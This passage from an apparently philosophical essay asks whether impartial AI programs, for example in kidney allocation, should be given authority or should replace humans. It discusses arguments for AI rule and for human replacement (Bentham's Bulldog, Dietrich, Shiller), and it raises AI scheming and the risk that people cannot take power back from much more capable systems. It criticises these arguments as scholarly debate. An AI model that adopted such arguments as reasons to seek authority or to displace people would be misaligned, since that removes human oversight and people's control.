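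None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a partial adviser from an impartial one. The ratings depended partly on how well the author argued and partly on whether participants thought the author was a machine, and neither would help the hospital choose between programs A and B. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. The hospital's panel would therefore probably scrutinise program A's decisions about prisoners and accept program B's.

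### Letting it decide

Even if the hospital solved the checking problem and everybody knew that the program was more impartial than any surgeon, that wouldn't give the program the right to decide. A spectator in court may be more impartial than the judge, and may even be right about the verdict, but she has no authority to sentence anyone.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know more than others about which ones are. But in his view, it doesn't follow that those people should rule.

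Estlund thinks that nobody may rule over others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so a claim to superior wisdom fails this test even when it is true. He still thinks the quality of decisions matters, because otherwise we might as well govern by tossing coins. He defends democracy partly by arguing that it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and that people can see this without agreeing on who is wise.

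The objection still applies to a program, even though it belongs to no party and has no wish to rule, because somebody has to decide how it weighs the time patients have waited for a kidney against the years they might gain from it. Two impartial programs with different weightings could disagree, one giving the kidney to a man of 60 who has waited six years and the other to a woman of 30 who has waited one. Whoever loses could accept that the program is impartial and still ask who gave it the right to use that weighting.

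A legislature could answer this question by authorising the program after a public debate and giving patients a right of appeal. Impartiality would then be a reason for choosing the program, as it is for choosing a judge, but the program's authority would come from the legislature.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be far more virtuous, intelligent and quick than we are. The post adds that we should first have strong evidence that they aren't scheming against us. They should also have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and willing to change their minds, and have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

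Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that handing decisions to AI systems would disenfranchise people, and replies that on several plausible views a way of making decisions is only as good as the decisions it produces. Estlund would reject those views. The essay also compares the handover to electing representatives, who already decide most things for us. But voters can dismiss their representatives, while people might be unable to take power back from systems much more capable than themselves.

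Whether Estlund is right depends on whether people can legitimately complain about being ruled well. The people of a colony seem to have such a complaint even if their foreign governor is excellent. But a patient who dies because the hospital relied on a committee instead of a program that made better decisions also has a complaint, and hers may be stronger. Giving a machine the final say seems easier to justify for a particular kind of decision, where most people agree about the aims and can withdraw its power, than for the direction of a whole society.

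### Giving way to it

In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that we should build machines to replace us. According to Landes and colleagues, he expected machines to become vastly better moral reasoners than people because they could be impartial and take all the relevant information into account. He concluded that we should let them multiply and eventually overtake us. He thought evolution had built some of our worst behaviour into us, so we couldn't catch up by reforming ourselves.

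Derek Shiller reached a similar conclusion from a different premise in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that if we can give future generations a much better world with little sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. We may one day be able to create artificial beings whose lives go much better than ours. Suppose the planet could support either ten billion people with lives worth 70 units each or ten billion artificial beings with lives worth 90. If we count everyone equally, the artificial population is better by 200 billion units. Shiller concluded that we should arrange our own extinction to make room for such beings. This wouldn't require killing anyone, because people could stop having children.

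Dietrich's argument is about how well machines would behave, while Shiller's is about how well their lives would go. A machine could be perfectly fair without having any experiences. If such machines replaced us, nobody would suffer injustice, but there might also be no lives worth living.

Dietrich's argument also treats moral superiority as a reason for one group to replace another. We don't give a donor kidney to whichever patient is more fair-minded, and a group of people doesn't lose its claim to exist because its neighbours behave better. An impartial machine would presumably agree, since it would have to count our interest in continuing to exist as well as its own. This objection doesn't work against Shiller, because in the gradual version of his proposal everyone alive lives out their life.

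In his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagines visitors from another planet who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better informed than we are. They study our history and conclude that we will never overcome our prejudices and that things here would go better without us. Williams thinks the question left for us at that point is which side we are on, and he doesn't try to show that the visitors are mistaken.

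Someone who helped the visitors would be assuming that humanity needs to justify itself to some higher authority, and Williams denied that there is one. He argued that things matter to people or to other creatures but not to the universe, so the universe has no point of view from which to judge us. His defence of loyalty to humanity therefore requires only that we are human and that our values are the ones we have to live by, not that human beings are the most important things in existence.

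The obvious objection is that a racist could say the same about his race. Williams replied that racists seldom offer "he's white" as a reason by itself. They usually claim that other races are less intelligent or more dangerous, and we can show these claims are false. By contrast, people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone.

This reply seems weak, because a racist who dropped the false claims and appealed openly to racial loyalty would still be prejudiced. Peter Singer makes a related objection to Williams's question about sides, which he says people ask in wars and ethnic conflicts to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. Williams's question would also be a poor answer if the visitors asked us only to stop keeping pigs in cages.

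But we can resist the visitors without a special loyalty to our species. An impartial person can accept that it would be wrong for them to remove any peaceful community, human or not, against its will. To answer Shiller, we would need something closer to Williams's view, because voluntary extinction removes nobody by force. Many people would think it a terrible loss if there were no more human beings, even if happier creatures took their place. Singer might call that a prejudice. Someone who shares the feeling could reply that her attachment to humanity is like her love for her children, which doesn't depend on their being happier than whoever could replace them.

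Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, calls the attraction of giving way a "lure of surrender", because handing somebody else the burden of healing the world would be a relief. He opposes giving way, arguing that only beings with a biological nervous system can feel the consequences of their actions, and that AI systems will therefore never have a reliable ethics. Sparrow has similar doubts about machines that have no lives of their own. But a surgeon can allocate kidneys well without having had kidney failure, so we would need to know how much a judge must have felt to judge well. Stewart's argument would also fail if somebody built a machine with feelings like ours, whereas Williams's question would still arise even if his visitors had all the feelings we have.

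### Whether the comparison is worth making

Comparing machines with people in impartiality can help developers decide what to aim for. If they only try to make a system judge as people do, they will copy our partiality, as St George's did when its screening program reproduced its staff's choices. The kidney surveys suggest a better aim, because they separate what people think should count from what influences them. A developer can then try to build a program whose choices don't vary with a patient's wealth, and a hospital can test the result. This is a much more useful aim than "make it impartial", which leaves out whom the program should be impartial between and in what respect.

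The comparison also makes us examine human judges more closely. Few people would have guessed from the opinions in the war crimes appeal that sympathy had influenced the outcome. Similarly, a hospital that modeled each surgeon's choices might discover that one of them favors married patients, although he sincerely says that marriage is irrelevant. He could correct this himself, or the hospital could leave marital status out of the files. Either change would be an improvement even if the hospital never used a program to allocate kidneys.

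The main danger is that people will give machines broad authority because of evidence that they are impartial in some narrow respect. Myers and Everett found that people already expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced whether people thought it right to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no reasons. If people are so easily influenced, an institution that wants to avoid an argument has an incentive to let a machine announce its decisions.

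Suppose Mr Hall is 68 and dies on the waiting list, and his daughter asks the hospital why he never got a kidney. A manager tells her that the program treats all patients alike and has passed every test for bias. That may be true for names, race and wealth, but the program also subtracts points for each year of a patient's age because a hospital committee chose that rule. She is entitled to hear the committee's reasons.
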